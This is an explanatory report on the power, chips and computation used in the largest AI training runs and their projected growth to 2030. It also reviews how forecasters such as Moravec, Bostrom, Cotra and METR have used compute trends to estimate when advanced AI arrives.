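**Power per chip** depends mainly on the generation of chip. The H100 figure is the chip's rated power, 700 W, multiplied by 2.03 to include the other IT equipment, following the method of Pilz and colleagues. The 760 W figure for The Dalles is uncertain. In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the same buildings held only about 110,000 H100-equivalents, which would mean 1,400 W per H100-equivalent and 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP from a gigawatt.

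The choice of number format can at most double the amount of training that a given amount of power supports. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and Nvidia have already trained models partly in 8-bit arithmetic. EPRI doubts that developers will get the full benefit, because less precise numbers can make training less effective and utilisation may fall.

**Utilisation** has the widest range. EPRI puts it at 30–40% for typical training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% for pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of existing data. They chose a low range because the Chinese companies they studied used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower memory and links.

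For reinforcement learning, they assume only 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. In this later stage, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good attempts. The chips spend much of the time generating attempts, which uses their arithmetic speed poorly. If a run spent half its time on pretraining at 40% and half on reinforcement learning at 10%, the average would be 25%, and a gigawatt would produce 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days.

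### How much energy a run uses

Using one gigawatt for 100 days consumes 2.4 TWh, before cooling and conversion losses. That is as much electricity as 230,000 American homes use in a year, or about 0.5% of what the world's data centres used in 2025. Epoch AI's cost model for a 1 GW site implies a cost of about $2.3 billion for 100 days.

The table compares this example with two real runs, using EPRI's figures for their power and duration.

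| Run | Power (MW) | Days | Energy (GWh) | Computation (FLOP) | Picojoules per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22 | 90–100 | about 50 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 9 |
| Grok 3 | 150 | about 120 | about 430 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 4 |
| 1 GW example | 1,000 | 100 | 2,400 | 4.5 × 10²⁷ | 2 |

The energy figures for GPT-4 and Grok 3 are probably too high, because they are calculated as if each site drew its full capacity throughout the run. They also include cooling, unlike the figure for the 1 GW example. Training Grok 3 took about 20 times as much computation as training GPT-4 but less than nine times as much energy, mainly because xAI used newer chips.

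### How this compares with the largest known runs

The largest known training run produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the run took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The 1 GW site in the example could do that much computation in 11 days.

Epoch AI also finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. If the largest training run had kept growing four- or fivefold a year after Grok 4, it would have reached 3.5–5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. A run of that size would need about a gigawatt of power for 100 days, which would take up most of the computing capacity at Colossus 2.

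There is no public estimate of a run that large. One possible reason is that developers often publish too little for outsiders to estimate the computation. Another is that growth has slowed. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a 2025 article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that OpenAI used less computation to pretrain GPT-5 than it used for GPT-4.5. Earlier GPT models had each taken roughly a hundred times as much as the one before.

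Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and OpenAI would probably have had to use about half its GPUs for three months. Josh You called that "pretty irresponsible" and didn't expect a pretraining run of this size until 2027. Reinforcement learning also offered similar improvements for much less computation at the time. But the computation it requires has risen quickly, so large pretraining runs may become attractive again.

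### Where the growth in training came from

Training computation has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year since 2018, and Epoch AI has divided this growth among its causes. Each cause's share is based on the logarithm of its growth rate, because the rates multiply.

| Cause | Growth per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 times | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 times | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 27% |

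The three rates multiply to only 3.6, less than the total, because developers publish different details for different models, so each rate comes from a different set of runs. For the models with all three figures, the product grew by a factor of 4.3 a year, close to the total.

Better utilisation may have contributed too. Across the 22 models with an estimate, it rose by about 10% a year, but the confidence interval runs from zero to 20%. Utilisation can't rise above 100%, so this source of growth is limited.

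Longer runs use more energy but don't need more power. More efficient chips reduce the power needed for a given speed. EPRI therefore divides the growth in computation by the growth in duration and in efficiency:

4 ÷ 1.26 ÷ 1.4 = 2.27 times a year

This is close to the 2.2-fold annual growth EPRI measured in the power of the largest training runs. The 1.26 figure comes from a broad set of well-known models. Run lengths for the largest models have grown faster, by about 50% a year in EPRI's data.

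Run lengths can't keep growing at this rate. A developer that waits before starting can use better chips and better training methods, and may overtake a competitor that started earlier. Suppose that progress in chips and methods raises the value of a day of training at a rate g a year. Of all the runs that end on a given date, one that lasts T years starts T years earlier, with worse technology, so its result is proportional to:

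T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that better methods reduce the computation needed by two-thirds each year, and that computing speed per dollar grows by a factor of 1.35 a year. Then g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's result. The confidence interval is about six to 14 months.

If the trend since 2020 continues, the largest runs will reach that length around May 2027, though it could be any time from August 2025 to September 2029. If run lengths then stopped growing and nothing else changed, training computation would grow about threefold a year instead of fourfold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, but demand for power would then grow faster.

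### Why one run rarely gets a whole site

Pilz and colleagues report that from 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned AI machines were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. Colossus was closer to being an exception, because xAI trained Grok 3 on the 100,000 or more GPUs it had installed there.

Companies have other uses for a large site. Developers run many experiments before a large run to find out which methods work, and they also need chips to serve their users. Owners may build more capacity than they expect a single run to need. EPRI reports that Amazon's New Carlisle site should be able to support one enormous run, but that Amazon may use it for smaller models or inference if such runs prove unnecessary. A site also stays in use after a run ends. Colossus, where xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4, now serves Anthropic, according to Epoch AI.

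Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers used in December 2025, including rented chips. The last column shows how much computation each could have done in 100 days if it had used all its chips for one training run at 40% utilisation.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | 100-day run (10²⁷ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
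| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 6.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 5.5 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 4.1 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 3.4 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 2.1 |

Even SpaceXAI could in theory have done four times as much computation as it took to train Grok 4. In practice, these chips are spread across many sites, and most were busy with other work.

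OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its capacity in terms of power. Its capacity roughly tripled each year, from about 0.2 GW in late 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW by the end of 2025. In 2025, about half its computing went to research and training and half to inference. The share for research and training was larger in 2024 than in 2025.

The final training run for a released model is a small part of the research half. Denain and Wu estimate its share of research and development spending on computing at three companies:

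- **OpenAI:** 9.6%, or about $500 million of $5 billion in 2024
- **Z.ai:** 12.3%
- **MiniMax:** 22.6%

Z.ai and MiniMax are much smaller Chinese developers that published their spending when they listed in Hong Kong. The rest of the money went on experiments, on generating training data and on models that the companies never released. MiniMax may have a higher share because it could learn from the leaders which methods work, but three companies are too few to establish this.

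These shares allow a more realistic estimate for 1 GW. Suppose a developer uses half of a 1 GW site for research and training, and a tenth of that half for final runs. Over a year, the final runs would get:

1.66 × 10²⁸ FLOP × 0.5 × 0.1 = 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is less than a fifth of the computation the whole site could provide to one run in 100 days. The share of chips given to the final run therefore affects the estimate more than any technical assumption does.

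The shares are uncertain. In 2025 Epoch AI wrote that AI power demand was split roughly equally among training, experiments and inference, which gives training a much larger share. Epoch AI may have counted more than the final runs of released models as training.

The split between training and inference could also change. EPRI cites a simple model in which developers should spend about equally on the two, because better training reduces the computation needed to give a good answer. But user demand may push inference above half. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports a May 2026 estimate that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

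Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five developers together probably used less than half. A country's total AI power is therefore an even worse guide to its largest training run than the size of its biggest site is.

### The 9 GW projection for 2030

Pilz and colleagues projected in 2025 that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would have two million chips, use hardware costing $200 billion and need 9 GW of power. It would run at 2 × 10²² FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, it could do about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, or about 140 times the computation used to train Grok 4.

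Their method is simple. They start with Colossus in March 2025 and multiply each figure by its past growth rate for five and a quarter years:

- **Chips:** 200,000 × 1.6^5.25 = 2.4 million
- **Hardware cost:** $7 billion × 1.9^5.25 = $204 billion
- **Power:** 300 MW × 1.9^5.25 = 8.7 GW

The rounded power growth rate of 2.0 times a year would give 11.4 GW instead, and the confidence interval for power growth gives a range of 3.5 to 19 GW.

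The projection depends just as much on its starting point. In June 2024 the leading machine in their data was a Meta cluster that needed only 40 MW. Growth at the same rate from there would give 1.9 GW in June 2030. Colossus was far larger than the machines before it, so projecting from it assumes that the leader in 2030 will be equally far ahead.

Pilz and colleagues think the chips and the money will probably be available. Two million chips would be between 1% and 27% of the world's production in 2030, depending on how fast factories expand. The cost also looks realistic by newer estimates. A 9 GW site with a PUE of 1.2 has 7.5 GW of IT power, and the hardware for that would cost about $197 billion at Epoch AI's 2025 prices. Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the main obstacle, since no known industrial site needed several gigawatts when they wrote. They think companies may have to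 spread training over several sites.

So far, the largest sites have grown faster than projected. The table compares the projection with sites in Epoch AI's data, with their IT power converted to facility power.

| Date | Projected power (GW) | Largest site (GW) | Projected H100-equivalents | Largest site (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 0.6 | 1.3 (Colossus 2) | 500,000 | 1.1 million (Colossus 2) |
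| June 2027 | 1 | 2.1 (Colossus 2, planned) | 1 million | 1.5 million (Colossus 2, reached in November 2026) |
| June 2028 | 2 | 2.7 (Fairwater Wisconsin, planned) | 3 million | 3.7 million (Hyperion, planned) |

The comparison overstates the sites' size relative to the projections, because Pilz and colleagues projected the size of a single machine and a site may contain several. The largest of the three chip groups at Colossus 2 has 220,000 chips and needs about 640 MW of facility power. That is very close to the 600 MW projected for 2026, although the projection was for 300,000 chips. Nobody outside the company knows how closely the groups work together.

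The number of chips is the least useful part of the projection because chips differ greatly in speed. New Carlisle already has more than half of the two million chips projected for 2030, but each is much slower than Nvidia's latest chips.

To reach 9 GW by June 2030, the largest site would have to grow by a factor of 1.8 a year from Fairwater's planned 2.7 GW. That is slower than the recent doubling every ten months, which is a factor of 2.3 a year. But no site under construction in Epoch AI's data comes close to 9 GW, and even the Arizona site SpaceX has proposed would have at most 6 GW.

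### Later projections for single training runs

In August 2025 EPRI projected that the largest individual training runs, as distinct from the largest machines, would need 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030, up from about 100 MW in early 2025. The middle of the 2030 range is close to the 9 GW projected by Pilz and colleagues. An Epoch AI extrapolation from 2024 gave 6 GW.

EPRI assumes that training computation will keep growing about 4.2 times a year, that energy efficiency will improve by 33–52% a year, and that training runs will lengthen by only 10–20% a year. The higher efficiency figure includes a switch to 8-bit training. EPRI drew thousands of random combinations from these ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation). In the central result, the power needed for training grows 2.6 times a year, and 80% of the results lie between 2.2 and 2.9.

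This is faster than the past rate of 2.2 times a year because EPRI expects the length of training runs to grow more slowly, which would require developers to use more chips at once. Developers may instead accept smaller runs, so EPRI also shows power continuing on its past trend, which gives the lower end of the range.

At EPRI's growth rates, the largest training run would need roughly 450 to 760 MW in December 2026. Several existing sites have that much power, so a single site could still support the largest run. The planned Fairwater site in Wisconsin could also support the run projected for 2028, if Microsoft and OpenAI were willing to use most of the site for it.

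The figures for 2030 are much less certain. EPRI doesn't model limits on electricity supply, and says it isn't clear that a 10 GW run will be feasible by then, even across several sites. It also expects growth in training computation to slow, almost certainly by the 2030s. If power kept growing by a factor of 2.6 each year from 8 GW in 2030, a single run would need 54 GW by 2032, about a tenth of average US power generation today.

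## What have forecasters inferred from these figures about when advanced AI arrives?

Forecasters have long used hardware trends to predict when advanced AI will arrive. They estimate how much computing such an AI would need, then find the year in which someone could afford it. Early forecasts based this estimate on the speed of the human brain, while newer ones use the computation needed to train a model. One of the newer forecasts, when its growth rates are updated with recent data, gives 2030 as the date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

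### Matching the speed of the brain

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec began with the retina, because computers could already do a similar job. According to *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), the retina detects edges and motion at a million points about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second

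Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹⁴ instructions per second by scaling up from the retina, which is about 100,000 times smaller. The best supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of that. But Moravec thought nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to make one "ersatz-human", so he expected human-level AI to arrive once that much computing power cost about $1,000. On the trend of the time, that would happen in the 2020s.

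In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used Moravec's figure as a lower bound and estimated an upper bound by counting signals between neurons. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, then rounded the product, 2.5 × 10¹⁷, to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Bostrom predicted that supercomputers would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. He added that AI researchers might have to wait up to ten more years for machines that fast.

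Ray Kurzweil chose a value in between, 10¹⁶. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected $1,000 to buy that speed around 2023. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he also predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass a Turing test, in which it must converse like a person.

Bostrom's predicted dates for supercomputers were accurate. Roadrunner reached ten times his lower bound in 2008, and China's TaihuLight was close to his upper bound by 2017, both measured in 64-bit arithmetic.

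The next table shows what each estimate would require today in 16-bit arithmetic. It assumes 760 W per H100-equivalent, the estimate for The Dalles, and $26.3 billion per gigawatt of IT power, based on Epoch AI's 2025 hardware price. At those rates, 10¹⁵ operations per second would cost about $20,000. The figures for Colossus in March 2025 imply $35,000, so the true costs could be nearly twice as high. The last column compares the IT power with the brain's 20 W, a figure from 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*.

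| Estimate | Operations per second | Hardware cost | IT power | Multiple of the brain's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec; Bostrom's lower bound | 10¹⁴ | $2,000 | 76 W | 4 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $200,000 | 7.6 kW | 380 |
| Bostrom's upper bound | 10¹⁷ | $2 million | 76 kW | 3,800 |
| Spiking neural network | 10¹⁸ | $20 million | 760 kW | 38,000 |
| Electrical model of each neuron | 10²² | $200 billion | 7.6 GW | 380 million |

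Moravec's hardware forecast was about right, since $1,000 in 1998 is worth about $2,000 now. Kurzweil's was too optimistic by a factor of more than a hundred, even after adjusting for inflation.

But estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain. Moravec's figure counts instructions, which are not the same as floating-point operations, and Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, converts it to only 10¹¹ FLOP/s. Other published estimates run as high as 10²⁸ FLOP/s, based on a theory that the brain computes with structures inside its cells.

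### The 2008 roadmap for brain emulation

The last two rows of the table come from a plan to copy a particular brain. Engineers would scan it in detail, turn the scan into a software model and run the model on a computer. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, argue that this wouldn't require anyone to understand how intelligence works, only how each small part behaves. Nobody knows how small the parts must be, so they calculated the computing speed for several levels of detail:

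speed = number of parts × operations per part per step × steps per second

A spiking neural network models the pulses that neurons send to each other. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations per connection per step and 1,000 steps per second. They give the result as 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but the product of these numbers is 10¹⁹. Using the correct figure would delay the dates by about four to six years, but the comparison below keeps their 10¹⁸.

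They then projected when each speed would cost $1 million in 2007 dollars. Speed per dollar had been increasing tenfold every 6.4 years for commodity computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Commodity trend | Supercomputer trend, as published | Supercomputer trend, from their price formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 | 2015 |
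| Spiking neural network | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| Electrical model of each neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| Chemistry of each neuron | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |

The last column corrects the published supercomputer dates, which are about seven years too early for the stated budget of $1 million. Those dates start from Roadrunner, which reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008, but Sandberg and Bostrom put its cost at about $100 million.

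The error matters more for a $1 billion project. To date one, Sandberg and Bostrom subtract 19.1 years from the commodity date and 11.1 years from the supercomputer date, which gives 2023 and 2008 for the spiking network. But in 2008, $1 billion would have bought only ten Roadrunners, with a combined 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom's price formula gives 2015 instead of 2008.

Real machines fall between the two trends. Frontier, which cost roughly $600 million, passed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic in 2022. Summit cost less, and its GPUs had a peak of about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic in 2018. So $1 billion could first buy the speed needed to run a spiking network sometime between 2015 and 2023, depending on the number format.

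A $1 million budget is still too small to buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. It buys AI hardware that runs at about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit. At the speed per dollar of El Capitan, which cost roughly $600 million, it would buy about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic. If speed per dollar keeps growing by a factor of 1.35 a year, $1 million will buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic around 2036.

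Memory is also a harder requirement to meet than arithmetic speed. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the spiking network needs 8,000 terabytes of memory. A thousand H100s have enough 16-bit speed but hold only 80 terabytes. Reading the whole model from memory a thousand times a second would take about 2.4 million H100s, more than the capacity of Colossus 2. A program could skip connections that carry no signal at a given moment, which would reduce the data read from memory but not the storage needed.

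### Energy, cooling and space

Supercomputers improved faster than single processors because builders kept adding processors. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that this growth might soon run into limits on energy, cooling and space. Growth did slow for scientific machines, whose top speed doubled every 13.5 months from 1993 to 2003 but most recently took four years to double. AI companies have kept growing by paying for gigawatts of power. Colossus 2 has as much IT power as 62 million brains use.

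That doesn't establish whether Colossus 2 can do the work of 62 million brains or of fewer, because estimates of the computation needed to match a brain vary widely. By Moravec's estimate, today's chips use only four times as much power as a brain for the same speed. To simulate the brain as a spiking network, they would use 38,000 times as much, or nearly a million times as much in 64-bit arithmetic at Frontier's efficiency.

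Sandberg later simulated the development of brain emulation 100,000 times, with random values for the level of detail, the budget, and progress in hardware, scanning and neuroscience. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) reports a median arrival date of 2064, if emulation ever arrives. Hardware was the last obstacle in 56% of the scenarios. Emulation needed far more energy than a brain uses in most scenarios, and more than the world's electricity production in some. Sandberg describes the inputs as largely personal guesses, so the percentages follow from those guesses and don't measure how likely each outcome is.

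### What if software is the limit?

Cheap hardware leads to AI only if someone can write the software. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines the common argument that human-level software would follow cheap human-level hardware within about two decades, giving human-level AI before 2060.

Sandberg explained their doubts in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. Some advances may require rare insights, or experiments that researchers can only run one after another, so ten thousand people working for one year probably can't replace a thousand people working for ten.

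The limiting factor also affects what happens after the first human-level AI. If hardware is the limit, developers will need nearly all the computing they can afford to run one, and can then add copies only as fast as they can get more hardware. If software is the limit, hardware will keep improving while researchers search for the missing ideas. Once researchers find them, developers can immediately use the surplus hardware, known as a hardware overhang, to run many copies or very fast ones. Shulman and Sandberg therefore expected human-level AI to arrive gradually if it came early and suddenly if it came late.

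AI has since developed more like the hardware-limited case, with the leading developers using as many chips as they can get. However, the argument doesn't distinguish between the computing needed to create an AI and to run it. Training a modern AI takes far more computing than running one copy, so even if advanced AI arrives early, there could be enough hardware to run a great many copies.

### From running a mind to training one

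Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, instead forecast when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model. Copies of such a model would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, put the brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and allowed ten times as much for running the model. Training must repeat that work for every piece of experience the model learns from:

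training computation = speed of the model × seconds per data point × number of data points

The number of data points grows with the number of parameters, which Cotra put at about 3 × 10¹⁴. The seconds per data point, called the effective horizon length, measure how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. Predicting the next word gives an answer within a second, while judging a business plan may take years. With a horizon of 30 seconds and one data point per parameter, the result is:

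10¹⁶ × 30 × 3 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 10³² FLOP

Cotra considered horizons from one second to several years, and three other comparisons with biology. The medians and weights below come from Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*. The remaining 10% of the weight covers the possibility that all the estimates are much too low.

| Comparison | Median training computation (FLOP, 2020 methods) | Weight | Year reached at recent growth |
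|---|---|---|---|
| Brain activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2024 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% | 2028 |
| Model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% | 2029 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2030 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% | 2033 |
| All brain activity during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2037 |

Cotra's own median year was about 2052, with an 8% chance before 2030. The last column instead starts from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025. Methods had improved threefold a year for five years, so this was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That figure is then projected forward at an assumed growth rate of 10.7 times a year, the recent rate discussed below.

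These dates show when the growth trend would reach each level, and are not predictions of AGI. The later ones would need implausible amounts of power. Even the medium horizon would take a training run of about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP in late 2030. If chips improve by a factor of 1.4 a year, the run would need about 9 GW for 8.6 months, roughly the power Pilz and colleagues projected for the largest machine that year.

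A machine of that size could also run about 1.7 million copies of the finished model at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s each. In this example, the copies would be available immediately, with no software delay.

### What the early forecasts missed

Moravec expected AI to arrive only once the computers it needed were cheap, but companies have bought expensive computers for AI. Colossus 2 cost an estimated $47 billion, more than 2,000 times as much as the machine Moravec thought too valuable to use for AI. The largest budget in the 2008 roadmap was only $1 billion.

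The leading AI machines have become faster more because of higher spending than because of falling prices. The growth rates from Pilz and colleagues imply that speed per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, and that spending accounted for about 70% of the growth in speed on a logarithmic scale.

Bostrom allowed for faster progress if funders came to appreciate AI's potential. Cotra modelled spending directly and capped it at 1% of the largest country's GDP, or roughly $300 billion for the United States today. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, judges that her assumptions about spending and chip prices were close.

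Cotra's error came mostly from underestimating algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given ability. Cotra assumed that this requirement would fall by a factor of about 1.3 each year, while Epoch AI later estimated a factor of three. Over six years, the difference compounds to a factor of about 150.

Cotra's main source was a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, because researchers can improve a narrow benchmark more easily than general ability. Later research found that the measured rate varies about tenfold between tasks. Progress is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the simple improvements, and faster at the limits of what AI can do. Cotra had warned that this part of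 the forecast was the least researched.

Growth in "effective" computing is the growth in computing multiplied by algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten puts it at a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with the 3.6 assumed in Cotra's forecast and in a later model by Tom Davidson. For the years after 2025, Cotra's assumptions, as Epoch AI summarises them, give a factor of only about 2.5 a year.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

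Davidson's 2023 model added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox replaced its growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements and got 2030. Astral Codex Ten notes that this agrees with current opinion, but the agreement isn't independent evidence, because many of the same people use the same data.

Some newer forecasts start from what AI can do. The research organisation METR measures the "time horizon" of AI agents, which is how long a person would need for the software tasks that an agent completes with a given reliability. The time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. It differs from Cotra's effective horizon length, which concerns how long it takes to get feedback during training.

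Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect the METR trend to computing. In their model, the time horizon depends on training computation multiplied by an efficiency factor for algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also need computing. When spending on chips grows steadily, algorithms settle into a steady rate of progress proportional to it, and so:

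growth of time horizon = constant × growth of research computing

If computing grew half as fast, the length of tasks AI can complete would double every 14 months instead of every seven. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues expect AI to complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

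As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within a family, the algorithms are nearly the same. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training computation over about four orders of magnitude, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation. The trend flattened somewhat for the largest models, so extra computation may bring less in future than the forecast assumes.

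### How much would a slowdown delay AI?

Delays in building data centres could have a similar effect to lower spending. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between deciding to invest and having working hardware. This would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. But a developer could give one training run a larger share of its chips, so the largest runs might keep growing for a while.

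The effect on AI depends on whether AI systems can use better ideas in place of experiments. Whitfill and colleagues assume that computing is the only limit on research, which rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on fixed hardware. *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity* attributes a three- to fourfold yearly improvement in algorithms at a leading company to 1.6 times as much labour and four times as much hardware. Adding AI researchers could help enormously if labour caused most of that improvement, but would help little if hardware caused nearly all of it. Labour and hardware have grown together, so the past trend doesn't show how much each contributed.

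*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model from November, allows for both effects. In the model, computing doubles every six months, and quadrupling research computing doubles the pace of progress. With the same computing, AI that outperforms top human experts makes research ten times as fast as AI that has only automated coding. Going from the weaker system to the stronger takes about 18 months, and the second half of that progress takes only the last three months.

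Solving the model's equations with slower growth shows how much computing matters at that stage:

| Growth of computing | Months from automated coding to expert-beating AI |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 18 |
| Doubles every 12 months | 22 |
| No growth | 31 |

Even a complete halt in growth delays advanced AI by only 13 months, because developers keep using the hardware they already have and AI keeps improving the research. Whitfill and colleagues estimate delays of several years, but their estimates cover a longer period and exclude AI's contribution to the research. A power shortage would therefore delay AI most if it came before AI could do much of the research.

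A pause at one company has a much smaller effect. Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, while smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project modelled this delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

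### Does computation determine ability?

Critics object that counting operations can't show when a machine will be able to think. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued that biological comparisons are a poor guide to how much computing an engineered mind needs, and expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* adds that estimating the computation needed for AGI is the hard part of the problem, and that Cotra's estimate is seriously wrong.

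Past progress in software supports the critics. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms for about 43,000. More recently, OpenAI pretrained GPT-5 with less computation than it used for GPT-4.5.

Defenders reply that many of the algorithms behind modern AI are decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power to use them, as Epoch AI points out. Experiments on new algorithms also need chips. Astral Codex Ten argues that progress since 2020 has come from scaling up and steady improvement, much as Cotra assumed, without the paradigm change Yudkowsky expected.

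There is better evidence that computation predicts how fast AI improves than that AGI requires any particular amount of it. Nobody has observed that threshold, and Cotra's median estimates of it differ by a factor of 10¹³. At recent rates, effective computing would grow by that factor in about 13 years, so even a very poor estimate of the threshold would change the predicted date by a decade or so. At the 2.5-fold yearly growth Cotra assumed after 2025, it would take 33 years. If shortages of power or money slow the growth of computing, the date will depend much more on the threshold.
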